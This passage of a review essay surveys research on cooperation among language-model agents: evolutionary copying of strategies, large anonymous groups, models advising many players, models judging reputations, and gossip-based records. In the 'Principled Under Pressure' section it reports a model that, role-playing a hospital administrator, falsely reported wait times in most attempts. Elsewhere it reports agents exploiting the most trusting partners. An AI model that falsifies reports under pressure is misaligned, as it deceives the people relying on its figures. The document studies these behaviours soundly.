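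The neutral strategies best show the models' own tendencies, because the prompt asked for neither kindness nor aggression. Under the plain prompt, they cooperated with each other in almost every round. Most opened by cooperating and then roughly copied the partner's last move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues suspect that post-training gave the models a preference for cooperation. The models may also have been familiar with tit-for-tat, since it is a textbook strategy and they used game theory even when the prompt disguised the game. GPT-4o agents behaved very differently in the donor game, where they had to judge strangers by their records and gave away less and less.

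### One step of copying

Willis and colleagues applied the Moran process, a copying rule, to populations of 12 players. After everyone plays everyone else, the program picks one player to clone, with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and the clone replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until all 12 players have the same attitude. If *n* players share an attitude and each earns *f*, the chance that the clone has that attitude is *nf* divided by the population's total payoff.

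Suppose a population has four players of each attitude, all using GPT-4o's strategies from the plain prompt. In each round, an aggressive player earns an average of 1.81 points against another aggressive player, 2.09 against a cooperative one and 2.26 against a neutral one. Its 11 matches earn it 22.8 points per round in total, compared with 27.2 for a cooperative player and 27.1 for a neutral one. The clone therefore has a 29.6% chance of being aggressive, slightly less than the one third expected by chance. The number of aggressive players has a 20% chance of rising to five and a 23% chance of falling to three, and otherwise stays the same.

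The disadvantage is small in any one step but accumulates over a run. Only 14 of 100 such runs ended with an all-aggressive population, compared with about 33 expected if payoffs made no difference. The rest ended all cooperative or all neutral, and both outcomes count as cooperation because the two groups behave almost identically.

When eight of the 12 players start out aggressive, the same payoffs give each kind of player 21.4 points per round, because cooperators earn well only from each other and there are too few of them to gain an advantage. As expected with equal payoffs, 66 of 100 runs ended aggressive, almost exactly the share of aggressive players at the start. Claude's aggressive strategies did worse against each other, earning 1.56 per round, so from the same start aggressive players earn 16.6 points while the others earn more than 20. Only 36 of Claude's runs ended aggressive.

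Willis and colleagues also ran the game with noise, which gave each move a 10% chance of being flipped. The share of runs that ended aggressive usually rose, for example from 16% to 37% with Claude's self-critique strategies. After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another mistake ends the cycle. Claude's cooperative strategies from the plain prompt earned 2.99 points per round against each other without noise and 2.07 with it. The researchers offer another explanation, that noise hides aggression because a player who suffers a defection can't tell whether it was deliberate and may let it pass.

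### Newer models on the same test

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran the same test on four newer models, with 500 runs per condition instead of 100. Each figure in the table below is the percentage of noise-free runs that ended with an all-aggressive population. If payoffs made no difference, the figure would be 33% when a third of the players start out aggressive and 67% when two thirds do.

| Model | One third aggressive, plain prompt | One third aggressive, self-critique | Two thirds aggressive, plain prompt | Two thirds aggressive, self-critique |
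|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 19 | 66 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 16 | 36 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 23 | 12 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 21 | 24 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 27 | 36 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 4 | 22 | 28 |

Under the plain prompt, the newer Claude and GPT models were at least as cooperative as the older ones. Self-critique made aggression more successful for all four newer models, with the largest effect for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when aggressive players started in the majority. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that a prompting technique meant to improve strategies can also favor aggressive ones.

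The warning is weaker than the percentages suggest, because "aggressive" refers to what the prompt asked for, not how the players behaved. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies from the plain prompt earned exactly 1 point per round against each other, the payoff of constant defection. After self-critique they earned 2.43, much closer to the 3 points of full cooperation, so a population that ends up with the self-critiqued strategies is labeled aggressive but mostly doesn't behave that way. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are more concerning. With the disguised prompt and an aggressive majority, 65% of its runs ended aggressive, and those strategies earned only 1.29 against each other.

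Noise worsened outcomes for every newer model. With an aggressive majority and noise, between 52% and 77% of runs ended aggressive, depending on the model and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost less cooperation to noise than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference was too small for Zúñiga Bolívar to rule out chance.

The larger number of runs makes the copying results more precise, but every run for a given model and prompt draws on the same 75 strategies, and a new set might behave differently. Each newer model also translated its own strategies into code, so some differences between models may come from how they wrote the code. Small gaps in the table therefore mean little. The drop from GPT-4o's 66% to GPT-5.4 Mini's 22% is large enough to take seriously, although the two models differ in size as well as age.

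The length of the match also matters. *CoopEval*, a comparison of mechanisms that could sustain cooperation, found that recent models consistently defect when a dilemma is played only once. Both results could come from a model that has learned game theory well, since defection scores higher in a single round and tit-for-tat does well over a thousand rounds.

### Hundreds of agents in anonymous groups

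*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by Willis, Zhao, Leibo and Du, simulates a population of 512 users, each with an AI assistant that plays in groups of four or 64 for 20 rounds. The assistants see how many others cooperated in earlier rounds, but not which ones, so they can neither respond to a particular player's past choices, as tit-for-tat requires, nor build a reputation.

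The assistants play three games. In the public goods game, the group doubles and shares what its members contribute. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group gives up 1 unit each, and otherwise nobody does. In the third game, players share a resource that regrows. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one.

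After each generation, every user looks at one random peer and copies that peer's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*βg*)). Here *g* is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β* sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. The main experiments use *β* = 1. At that setting, a user with a payoff of 0.4 has a 55% chance of copying a peer with 0.6, and the peer would have a 45% chance of copying the user. If half the population has each attitude, with payoffs of 0.4 for one and 0.6 for the other, the attitude with the higher payoff gains about 2.5 percentage points in a generation. Even the largest possible gap gives only a 73% chance of copying, so selection is quite weak.

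The table below gives the average final state of the populations. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the lowest total the game allows and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 63% | 10% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 19% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
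| Shared resource | 54% | 90% | 20% | 14% |

These figures come from runs in which each agent played 16 games per generation. The researchers found almost the same results with four.

In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. Part of the reason is that contributors get less back in larger groups. For each unit put into the public goods game, the contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97. Restoring the old return would require a multiplier of 32 instead of 2. If the multiplier stays fixed, increasing group size therefore works much like lowering the benefit-to-cost ratio. An earlier version of the paper raised the multiplier from 2 to 3 and found that groups with the same mix of strategies did about as well as before, but that test involved no selection.

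Large groups also weaken retaliation. A typical collective strategy written by Claude cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating as long as at least half the other players did so in the round before. It stops cooperating after two others defect in a group of four, but only after 32 defect in a group of 64, so a selfish player in the larger group can defect and be nearly certain that its own choice won't trigger retaliation. The collective risk game has the same problem. If every other player contributes with a probability of one half, one player's contribution decides the outcome 38% of the time in a group of four and about 10% of the time in a group of 64.

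The earlier version gave another explanation for the success of collective strategies in small groups, at least in the shared resource game. Some groups of four will by chance consist entirely of collective players, who then do so well that many other players copy them. If half the population is collective, a collective player's three partners are all collective one time in eight, but in a group of 64 this practically never happens. Playing 16 games instead of four should average out most of this luck, but it hardly changed the results, so lucky groupings probably explain little in the newer version.

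Weaker selection seems to have preserved some of the cooperation in small groups. When the researchers raised *β* to 4, so that a payoff gap of 0.2 gave a 69% chance of copying, the share of collective users generally fell. The researchers also tried four different words in the prompts for collective strategies. In the shared resource game, "collective" produced strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those produced by "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial", so a user who asks an assistant to be collective may not get what they wanted.

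### When models meet each other

Willis, Du and colleagues and Zúñiga Bolívar gave every player in a population the same model. Such experiments measure how well a model does among copies of itself, which a developer can test before release. They can't show whether users would choose that model if rival models were available, or what happens when one model's generous agents meet another's selfish ones.

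In the population of 512, the winning model depended on group size. In the shared resource game with groups of four, Gemini's users made up 84% of the final population, split equally between collective and selfish attitudes. Gemini's selfish strategies often open by cooperating, so even a selfish majority can preserve the resource. In groups of 64, selfish strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini, which defect more often, made up 66% of the population in the public goods game and 79% in the collective risk game. These strategies spread even though a population made up entirely of them would do badly.

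The earlier version, from February 2026, had a different winner. It mixed six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, and used a harsher rule under which the 64 agents with the highest payoffs kept their strategies and the others copied agents in proportion to payoff. Claude Haiku 4.5 with an "exploitative" prompt won all 100 runs of the public goods game at both group sizes. In the version from three months later, selfish strategies by the same model held only 6% of the population in that game with groups of 64. The competitors, the copying rule and the wording of the prompts had all changed, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Such rankings describe how a model does against a particular set of opponents. Cooperation lost in large groups in both versions, but in the February version collective strategies won all 100 runs of the shared resource game with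 groups of four.

### When one model advises many players

In a mixed population, a model can also influence both sides of an interaction without its users knowing. *Sustaining Cooperation in Populations Guided by AI* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies this mathematically, with the models as the players. Each model advises a fixed share of a very large population and tries to maximise its clients' total payoff. Clients follow their model's instructions, meet at random and don't know which model advises their opponent.

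The donor game shows the effect most simply. Suppose a model advises a share *p* of all players and tells a client to help. The client loses *c*, and the recipient, who gains *b*, is another of the model's clients with probability *p*. Helping therefore benefits the model's clients as a group, on average, when *pb* exceeds *c*. Nowak and Sigmund found the same condition for reputation, but with the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record instead of market share. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, a model that advises more than half of all players should tell them to help, even if the game is played only once.

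Shaki and colleagues work through a prisoner's dilemma in which one model advises 90% of the players and another advises 10%. Each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 5 and the defector loses nothing. In the only equilibrium, the large model tells all its clients to cooperate and the small model tells all its clients to defect. The large model's clients lose 2.3 on average, while the small model's clients lose 0.4 because 90% of the players they meet cooperate. Market shares are fixed in this example, but if users could switch to the model whose clients did better, as in the population of 512, the cooperative model would lose users to the exploitative one.

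When the game repeats, the large model can respond. Folk theorems in game theory prove that patient players in a repeated game can sustain many outcomes, including cooperation, by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. The usual proof doesn't work here because the models can't tell which of them to punish. Suppose three models advise 50%, 30% and 20% of the players and have all been recommending cooperation. Then the largest model's clients report that 20% of their opponents defected. The smallest model may have told all its clients to defect, or the middle one may have told two thirds of its clients to.

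Shaki and colleagues prove that a folk theorem still holds. If future rounds count enough toward each model's payoff, any achievable outcome can be an approximate equilibrium as long as each model receives at least what it could guarantee itself regardless of what the others did. In an approximate equilibrium, no model could gain more than a tiny amount by changing only its own instructions.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't show that it is likely. Constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma is also an equilibrium of the repeated game if each model advises only a small share of the players, and the proof gives no reason to expect the better outcome instead. The theorem's assumptions also differ considerably from current practice. Shaki and colleagues note that developers typically optimise today's models to be useful to individual users, and a model trained that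 way has no reason to consider the benefit to its other clients when it advises one of them.

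## How language models judge who deserves help

A chatbot that many people consult can affect how much they cooperate, even if it never advises anyone on whether to cooperate. Someone who hears that Ana refused to help Ben may ask the chatbot what to think of her. If enough people ask the same chatbot and believe it, its judgments become the population's reputation norm. Pires and colleagues measured the norms that 21 language models apply to such cases, then calculated how much cooperation each norm would support.

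### 43,200 verdicts

Each prompt describes one encounter. For example, the model might read that it knows Omar and Mei, that it thought badly of Mei when it last saw her deal with someone, and that Omar has now chosen not to help her. It must then give its opinion of Omar in one word, "good" or "bad". The researchers created 43,200 prompts by combining five phrasings, 240 ordered pairs of names, nine contexts, two reputations for the recipient and two actions by the donor. There are 10,800 prompts for each of the four combinations of reputation and action that a second-order norm covers.

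A model's norm then consists of four numbers, the percentage of "good" verdicts in each situation. The table lists them for eight of the models.

| Model | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 0 | 96 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 15 | 100 | 62 |
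| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 100 | 69 |
| Grok 2 | 100 | 0 | 72 | 51 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96 | 0 | 46 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 2 | 27 | 83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 85 | 100 | 84 |

The models largely agree about good recipients. Nineteen of the 21 approved of helping them every time. All but Llama 2 7B, which approves of nearly everyone, condemned at least three quarters of the refusals to help them.

Language models disagree about how to treat recipients with bad reputations. Fourteen models, excluding Llama 2 7B, approved of helping these recipients at least 95% of the time, but their approval of refusing to help ranged from 3% to 73%. These models fall between image scoring, where refusing is always bad, and simple standing, where refusing can be justified. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mix image scoring with shunning, and Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro follow no clear rule. Only Llama 3.3 70B comes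 close to stern judging.

In most model families, the newer and larger versions approve of more refusals to help. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved of refusing a recipient with a bad reputation 31% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. Pires and colleagues interpret this as a move to a more complex norm that takes reputations into account. But some of the increase is general leniency, because GPT-4o also approved of 20% of refusals to help recipients with good reputations, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

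Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Phi-4 and Llama 2 13B often gave answers that the researchers' program could not read as "good" or "bad", and the averages leave those answers out. In most of these answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 declined to judge, particularly when the donor had refused to help. Claude's 62% therefore covers only the cases it judged. People may be similarly reluctant. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) found that participants given everyday scenarios rated a justified refusal as neither good nor bad, an opinion that a format with only two answers can't record.

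### From verdicts to cooperation

Pires and colleagues forecast a norm's effects by simulating a population of 100 players who all adopt the model's judgments. Some players help everyone, some help nobody, and discriminators help only people in good standing. Reputations settle much faster than strategies change. At each step, one player has a 1% chance of switching to a random strategy. Otherwise, that player compares payoffs with another player and probably copies the other's strategy if it earns more.

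The population can contain the three strategies in 5,151 proportions. For each mixture, the researchers multiplied the fraction of time the population spends in it over the long run by the chance that an encounter in it ends in help. The sum of these products is the cooperation index, which is highest for stern judging, followed by simple standing, image scoring and shunning.

One mixture is enough to see where this order comes from. Suppose there are 60 discriminators, 30 free-riders and 10 unconditional helpers, nobody makes mistakes, *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. Under stern judging, discriminators always do the right thing and stay good. Unconditional helpers look good only after meeting a good recipient, and free-riders only after meeting a bad one. If *h* is the share of people in good standing, then *h* = 0.6 + 0.1*h* + 0.3(1 − *h*), so *h* = 0.75 and a free-rider looks good a quarter of the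 time. Given one turn in each role, a free-rider receives help with probability 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25 and earns 1.25. A discriminator receives help with probability 0.7 and gives it with probability 0.75, which leaves 2.75. The same calculation for the other norms gives these payoffs:

| Norm | People in good standing | Discriminator earns | Unconditional helper earns | Free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
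| Stern judging | 75% | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Simple standing | 77% | 2.73 | 2.50 | 1.19 |
| Image scoring | 25% | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Shunning | 0% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Under image scoring, discriminators again do worse than unconditional helpers, because refusing to help damages their reputations. Under simple standing they do better, but only by 0.23, a lead that chance can easily erase. The lead is a full point under stern judging, which also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps free-riders. Under shunning, everyone ends up with a bad reputation, and discriminators do no better than free-riders.

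GPT-4o's norm looks like simple standing but supported much less cooperation. With its four percentages in the same example, discriminators earn 2.51, unconditional helpers 2.50 and free-riders 1.46. The discriminators' lead over unconditional helpers nearly disappears. Free-riders do better than before because GPT-4o sometimes approves of their refusals, which gives them good reputations they don't deserve.

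These forecasts depend on everyone consulting one model and always believing it. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much people follow a model's advice when they judge others' cooperation.

### When opinions are private

The forecasts also assume that everyone holds the same opinion of each player. When opinions are private, Llama 3.3 70B goes from the best of the models to one of the worst.

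Two stern judges who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does. Suppose Ana and Dev start out agreeing about everyone, but mistakes then lead them to disagree about a share *x* of people. This disagreement carries over into each new set of verdicts, and further mistakes add to it. If each judge errs 1% of the time, exactly one of them errs about 2% of the time, so the next share is 0.98*x* + 0.02(1 − *x*).

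The share of people Ana and Dev disagree about passes a quarter after about 17 verdicts on each person and keeps growing until it reaches one half. At that point, Ana's opinion of someone gives no clue to Dev's, and free-riders have as good a reputation as anyone else. Helping no longer improves a person's reputation, so there is no selfish reason to help.

Under image scoring, which ignores the recipient's standing, the share of people Ana and Dev disagree about stays at 2%. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) shows this more generally, with the same equations for image scoring under public and private assessment. Under simple standing, a disagreement about the recipient becomes a disagreement about the donor only when the donor refuses to help. If donors refuse half the people Ana and Dev disagree about, the share settles at about 4%.

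That suggests simple standing should cope fairly well with private opinions, but in simulations by Pires and colleagues, only norms close to image scoring kept a moderate level of cooperation. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki report that simple standing can remain stable. The results may differ because stability concerns whether a cooperative population can resist a few invaders, while the cooperation index also counts the time a population spends in mixtures of strategies that cooperate little, which arise through mutation and chance.

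An inconsistent judge creates disagreements even between people who share the same opinions. Say Ana and Dev both think well of Ben, and each asks GPT-4o about a donor who refused him. If the verdicts are independent draws, as the simulation assumes, they will differ 32% of the time. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, they would differ less than 1% of the time. In the actual tests, though, the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer, so the verdicts varied with the names, wording and context in the prompt. Two people who typed the same question would probably get the same reply, but people seldom describe an incident in the same words.

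People who consult the same chatbot can still disagree about who deserves help, because each person's question includes their own opinion of the recipient. They need a common record. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) models a remedy in which appointed observers broadcast one opinion of each person and everyone acts on it. Gossip is a less formal remedy, and in Pires and colleagues' model one exchange of opinions per player removes about 63% of the disagreement. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes earlier work in which a population without any remedy may split into subgroups that hardly cooperate with each other. The drift of newer models towards simple standing is therefore good for a platform with public ratings but bad for people who rely on their own impressions.

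### Names, contexts and instructions

The prompts indicated gender and origin only through names, but changing either shifted the average share of good verdicts by up to almost 10%. Models were more lenient toward a woman who refused to help a man than toward a man who refused to help a woman. Context had a larger effect. When the prompt specified what the recipient needed and what helping would cost, such as money for food, models were almost 40% less likely to excuse someone for refusing to help a bad recipient than when it only mentioned a request for help. Llama 3.3 70B, the only stern judge, was among the models most sensitive to such details, which makes its high cooperation score less reliable.

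Pires and colleagues then added one of four instructions to the prompts for four models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The instruction to maximise cooperation pushed all four towards image scoring. Gemini's approval of helping a bad recipient rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing to help one fell from 70% to 44%. The models seem to have taken the instruction to mean praising help and condemning refusals. Judging this way could well reduce cooperation when reputations are public, because good norms depend on excusing some refusals, but it would be sensible if opinions were private.

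The models judged refusals to help bad recipients more harshly when the prompt asked whether a verdict rewarded cooperation and discouraged non-cooperation. The other two instructions had less predictable effects. When the prompt asked what the model would have done in the donor's place, Phi-4's approval of refusing a bad recipient rose from 53% to 84%, but Llama 3.1 8B's approval of helping a good recipient fell from 85% to 42%. When the prompt asked what would happen if everybody judged as the model did, Llama approved of helping a good recipient only 2% of the time. A population that followed these judgments would soon have almost nobody left in good standing. Qwen's figures moved by no more than 7 percentage points. When one added sentence can overturn a model's norm, that norm is a poor guide to how the model will judge in another company's product.

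### When one member of a group is bad

For groups, Wei and colleagues summarise the successful norms in a slogan, "all good, help; one bad, halt".

Good players can deter free-riding by withholding contributions as soon as they see one bad member. Suppose three players can each put 1 into a pot that is doubled and split equally. If all three contribute, each gains 1. A lone free-rider gets a third of a pot of 4, or 1.33, which is more than they would gain by contributing. If the other two withhold, the free-rider gets nothing. A norm that waited until all the others were bad would almost never punish anyone while free-riders are rare, because they would seldom be in the same group.

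Some of the successful norms work with smaller returns than others. Wei and colleagues derive an approximate minimum for *R*, the factor by which the pot grows. If each kind of mistake happens 2% of the time, the minimum is about 1.09 for the least robust of these norms and 1.01 for the most robust.

Twelve of the 128 successful norms have a tipping point in reputations because they make it hard for a bad player to recover. Suppose a bad player can regain good standing only by contributing in a group where both other members are good. If a share *h* of the population is good, the chance of meeting such a group is *h*², which is 81% when *h* is 0.9 and 4% when *h* is 0.2. Suppose also that 5% of deserved good verdicts come out bad by mistake, and that deserved bad verdicts never come out good. Good players then become bad at a rate of 0.05*h*, and bad players recover at a rate of 0.95*h*²(1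 − *h*). These rates are equal when about 94% or 6% of the population is good. A population that starts with more than 6% good players moves toward 94%, and one that starts with fewer declines until everyone is bad.

Mistaken good verdicts can prevent the slide by restoring the good standing of a few players, who can then restore others. For one such norm, Wei and colleagues found no tipping point as long as mistaken bad verdicts were no more than about 20 times as common as mistaken good ones. A judge is dangerous if it errs only by being too harsh, and Llama 3.1 8B came close to this when it had to imagine that everyone judged the same way.

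Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges of a three-player game. They asked 50 times about each combination of the player's reputation, the other two players' reputations and the player's action. Under a basic prompt, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every case, much like image scoring.

Two more detailed prompts changed this somewhat. One summarised what the leading eight norms have in common. The other included an instruction to favour rules that sustain cooperation and deter free-riding, and a statement that withholding can be acceptable as a sanction. With either prompt, the models approved less often of contributing alongside bad players and more often of withholding, most clearly when both other players were bad. When exactly one was bad, the case that matters for stability, they approved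 of withholding in only a minority of answers.

Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are too forgiving to prevent exploitation in the long run. Theory supports that conclusion, but the test was demanding. The summary of the leading eight covers only two-player games, and the researchers note that the intuitive way to extend it to a group is to withhold cooperation when everyone else is bad, which is roughly what the models did. Ordinary morality also supports a judge who objects to hurting an innocent third player. Although the prompts named the actions "X" and "Y" to avoid loaded words, they described X as voluntarily shouldering a personal burden for a shared outcome, which invites approval. GPT-5's strictness about refusals can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's leniency in the test by Pires and colleagues, because the game and the question both differed.

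### Judging and playing

An agent has to give up some of its own resources to help someone in a game, but not to call someone "bad". Theorists treat helping and judging as separate decisions. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), for example, distinguishes how a player acts on a partner's reputation from how the player assesses a donor's behaviour.

GPT-4o's judgments of donors would have been a poor predictor of its own giving. When judging, it approved of every donor who helped a good recipient and condemned four out of five refusals. But in the ten-generation donor game, where the prompt told agents to finish with as many units as possible, it gave little at first and less later.

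In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open-weight models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. The prompt showed the stranger's recent moves and a public score from −5 to +5 that rose by one for each cooperation and fell by one for each defection. Defecting gives a higher payoff in a single round whatever the stranger does, so a purely selfish player would ignore the score.

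The models still used the score when deciding whether to cooperate. The three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with strangers who scored at least +3 than with those who scored −3 or below. For the two instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, the difference was 37 points. Telling the players that their own move would go on a public record raised cooperation by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 among the others. When the record was private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect score than against those with +4, which Jung and colleagues interpret as exploiting the most trusting partners.

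The reasoning models also cooperated more when the prompt gave no reputation, 60% of the time against 20%, but only ten of the 1,010 trials were of this kind, so the gap may be largely noise.

These results show that small models respond to reputation when they play. They don't test whether a player excuses a deserved refusal, because the score counts every defection alike and the history omits whom the stranger refused. Pires and colleagues had tested one of the two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, as a judge, and it approved of refusing a bad recipient about 1% of the time. A player that judged this way should keep helping strangers with low scores, but Jung and colleagues report reputation effects only for each group of models, so we can't tell whether Llama did. In a separate test with a repeated partner, Llama cooperated 28 points more often just after being exploited than after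 mutual cooperation, which is at least consistent with its disapproval of refusals as a judge.

In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson tested the same model as both judge and actor, though outside the donor game. In one scenario, Dana is a hospital administrator whose job depends on reporting a shorter average wait than the true 38 minutes. One prompt asks which option Dana should choose, and another tells the model that it is Dana and asks it to act. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that reporting the true figure was right, but entered a false one in 20 of 32 attempts as Dana. It took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed a screening step, and did so less often when the prompt removed the pressure.

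Some of the gap arose because the judging prompt let the model reason before it answered, while the acting prompt demanded a single letter. When the model reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choice came closer to its judgement. The gap also depended on post-training. Meta's released version of Llama 3.1 8B showed it, but the test detected no gap in Qwen 2.5 7B or in Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same underlying weights as Llama. Qwen 2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B are both among the 21 judges, so a verdict on Omar may be a fair guide to how Qwen would treat Mei, but a worse guide to how Llama would.

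## Gossip and reputation records among agents

In the ten-generation donor game, the program showed every donor an accurate three-step record of earlier gifts. Zhu and colleagues criticised that arrangement and built ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), in which agents learn about a stranger only from someone who has dealt with that stranger and may be careless or lie. They wanted to find out whether selfish agents can sustain cooperation using only these reports.

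### Who acts, who watches and who hears

The main test is a donor game with nine agents, in which helping costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 5. In each round the program pairs two agents that have never met, and the donor chooses to cooperate or defect. The recipient is the only other agent that sees the choice. It picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of up to 150 words, which the program adds to a log that everyone can read. For example, when an agent called Max refused to help Luke, Luke chose criticism and wrote that Max's repeated defection undermined trust.

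Before each decision, an agent receives this log and a memory of its own encounters. The memory includes reflections, which are short notes the agent writes after each encounter on how best to pursue its goal. The prompt describes the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and gives it the goal of maximising its own payoff.

As Zhu and colleagues say, this goal does not prescribe cooperation or reputation tracking, but other parts of the prompt come close. Donors read that the recipient's message will stay in the log permanently and may affect how others treat them. Recipients read that they can use the log to judge whether a donor is trustworthy. An agent still has to work out whether a good reputation is worth 1 unit, but it doesn't have to come up with the idea of reputation on its own.

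Nine agents form 36 pairs and the game lasts 36 rounds, so each agent gives four times and receives four times. The prompt states the number of rounds in the finite version, but in the "infinite" version it states that rounds will continue indefinitely. The program still stops after 36. An indefinite game would contradict the rule that no pair meets twice, since nine agents run out of new partners after 36 rounds. An agent could have noticed this by counting the names in the log, but the experiment depends on agents believing the prompt.

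### When a good name is worth its cost

Backward induction rules out cooperation among perfectly selfish players who know when the game ends. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation also fails in an endless game if only the recipient sees the donor's choice. The two never meet again and nobody else learns what happened, so helping lowers the donor's payoff by *c* and brings no later benefit.

Public information changes this. Let *γ* be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a payoff in an agent's next encounter counts compared with the same payoff now. Suppose everyone helps players with clean records and never again helps anyone who has defected. A player who always helps takes turns paying *c* and receiving *b*, which is worth

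−*c* + *γb* − *γ*²*c* + *γ*³*b* − … = (*γb* − *c*)/(1 − *γ*²).

A player who defects receives nothing from then on and has no reason to give anything, so defecting is worth 0. Helping is therefore at least as good when *γ* is at least *c*/*b*, the condition under which full public records can sustain cooperation. Zhu and colleagues claim that the same condition suffices if everyone sees only the recipients' messages.

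With *c* = 1 and *b* = 5, the threshold for *γ* is 0.2. At *γ* = 0.5, a donor who helps loses 1 now, expects to gain 5 at half value next time, loses 1 at quarter value after that, and so on, for a total of 2. At *γ* = 0.1, the total is about −0.5, so a selfish donor should refuse.

One agent, DeepSeek-V3.1 running as a reasoning model at *γ* = 0.5, did this calculation and put the value of cooperating at about 2 and of defecting at about −0.333. The second figure is what a donor would get by defecting once and then helping everyone forever while receiving nothing. A selfish donor who received nothing would stop helping and get 0, so the model slightly undervalued defection, but its choice to cooperate was correct.

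The proof for gossip has a gap. In Zhu and colleagues' strategy, donors refuse anyone whom a recipient has reported for defecting, and recipients truthfully report what donors do. Suppose Ben is a known defector and Ana, whose record is clean, must decide whether to help him. If she refuses, Ben truthfully reports that she defected, and nobody ever helps her again. If she helps, she keeps her clean record, which at *γ* = 0.5 makes helping worth 2. She does better by helping Ben, so the threat meant to deter him from defecting is not credible. Image scoring fails in the same way.

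A norm that excuses refusals to help known defectors would remove Ana's difficulty, so the conclusion may well hold even though this strategy doesn't support it. Written messages could in principle support such a norm because they can include reasons. But in ALIGN, Ben writes the message about Ana, and he has no incentive to explain that he deserved her refusal. The audience would have to look up Ben's own record and discount his complaint.

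Even a sound proof would show only that cooperation is possible. Universal defection remains an equilibrium with gossip, because a donor gains nothing from a good reputation if nobody acts on it.

### Eight models with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues ran five games per condition with each of eight models, and every agent in a game used the same model. The table gives the percentage of donors' choices that were cooperative at *γ* = 0.99. Zhu and colleagues class the models in the last four rows as reasoning models.

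| Model | "Infinite" game, no gossip | "Infinite" game, gossip | Finite game, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |

Without gossip, six of the eight models never cooperated, whereas with it all of them cooperated most of the time. Cooperation varied widely between runs of the same model. Gemini averaged 60% with a standard error of 22 points over five runs, so some of its populations cooperated almost throughout and others hardly at all. One would expect this in a game where both cooperation and universal defection are equilibria.

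In the finite game, gossip made no difference to five models and almost none to o4-mini, as the theory predicts for selfish players. GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Maverick cooperated anyway. Zhu and colleagues call this irrational over-cooperation, a judgement that belongs to the dispute over whether reasoning makes models less cooperative. GPT-4o Mini's agents did earn 1.92 units per encounter, though, while the agents that followed the equilibrium earned nothing. (Zhu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o Mini cooperated 23% of the time in the finite game without gossip. The same row of figures appears in their results for another game, and the earnings in it fit only that other game, so it is probably a misprint.)

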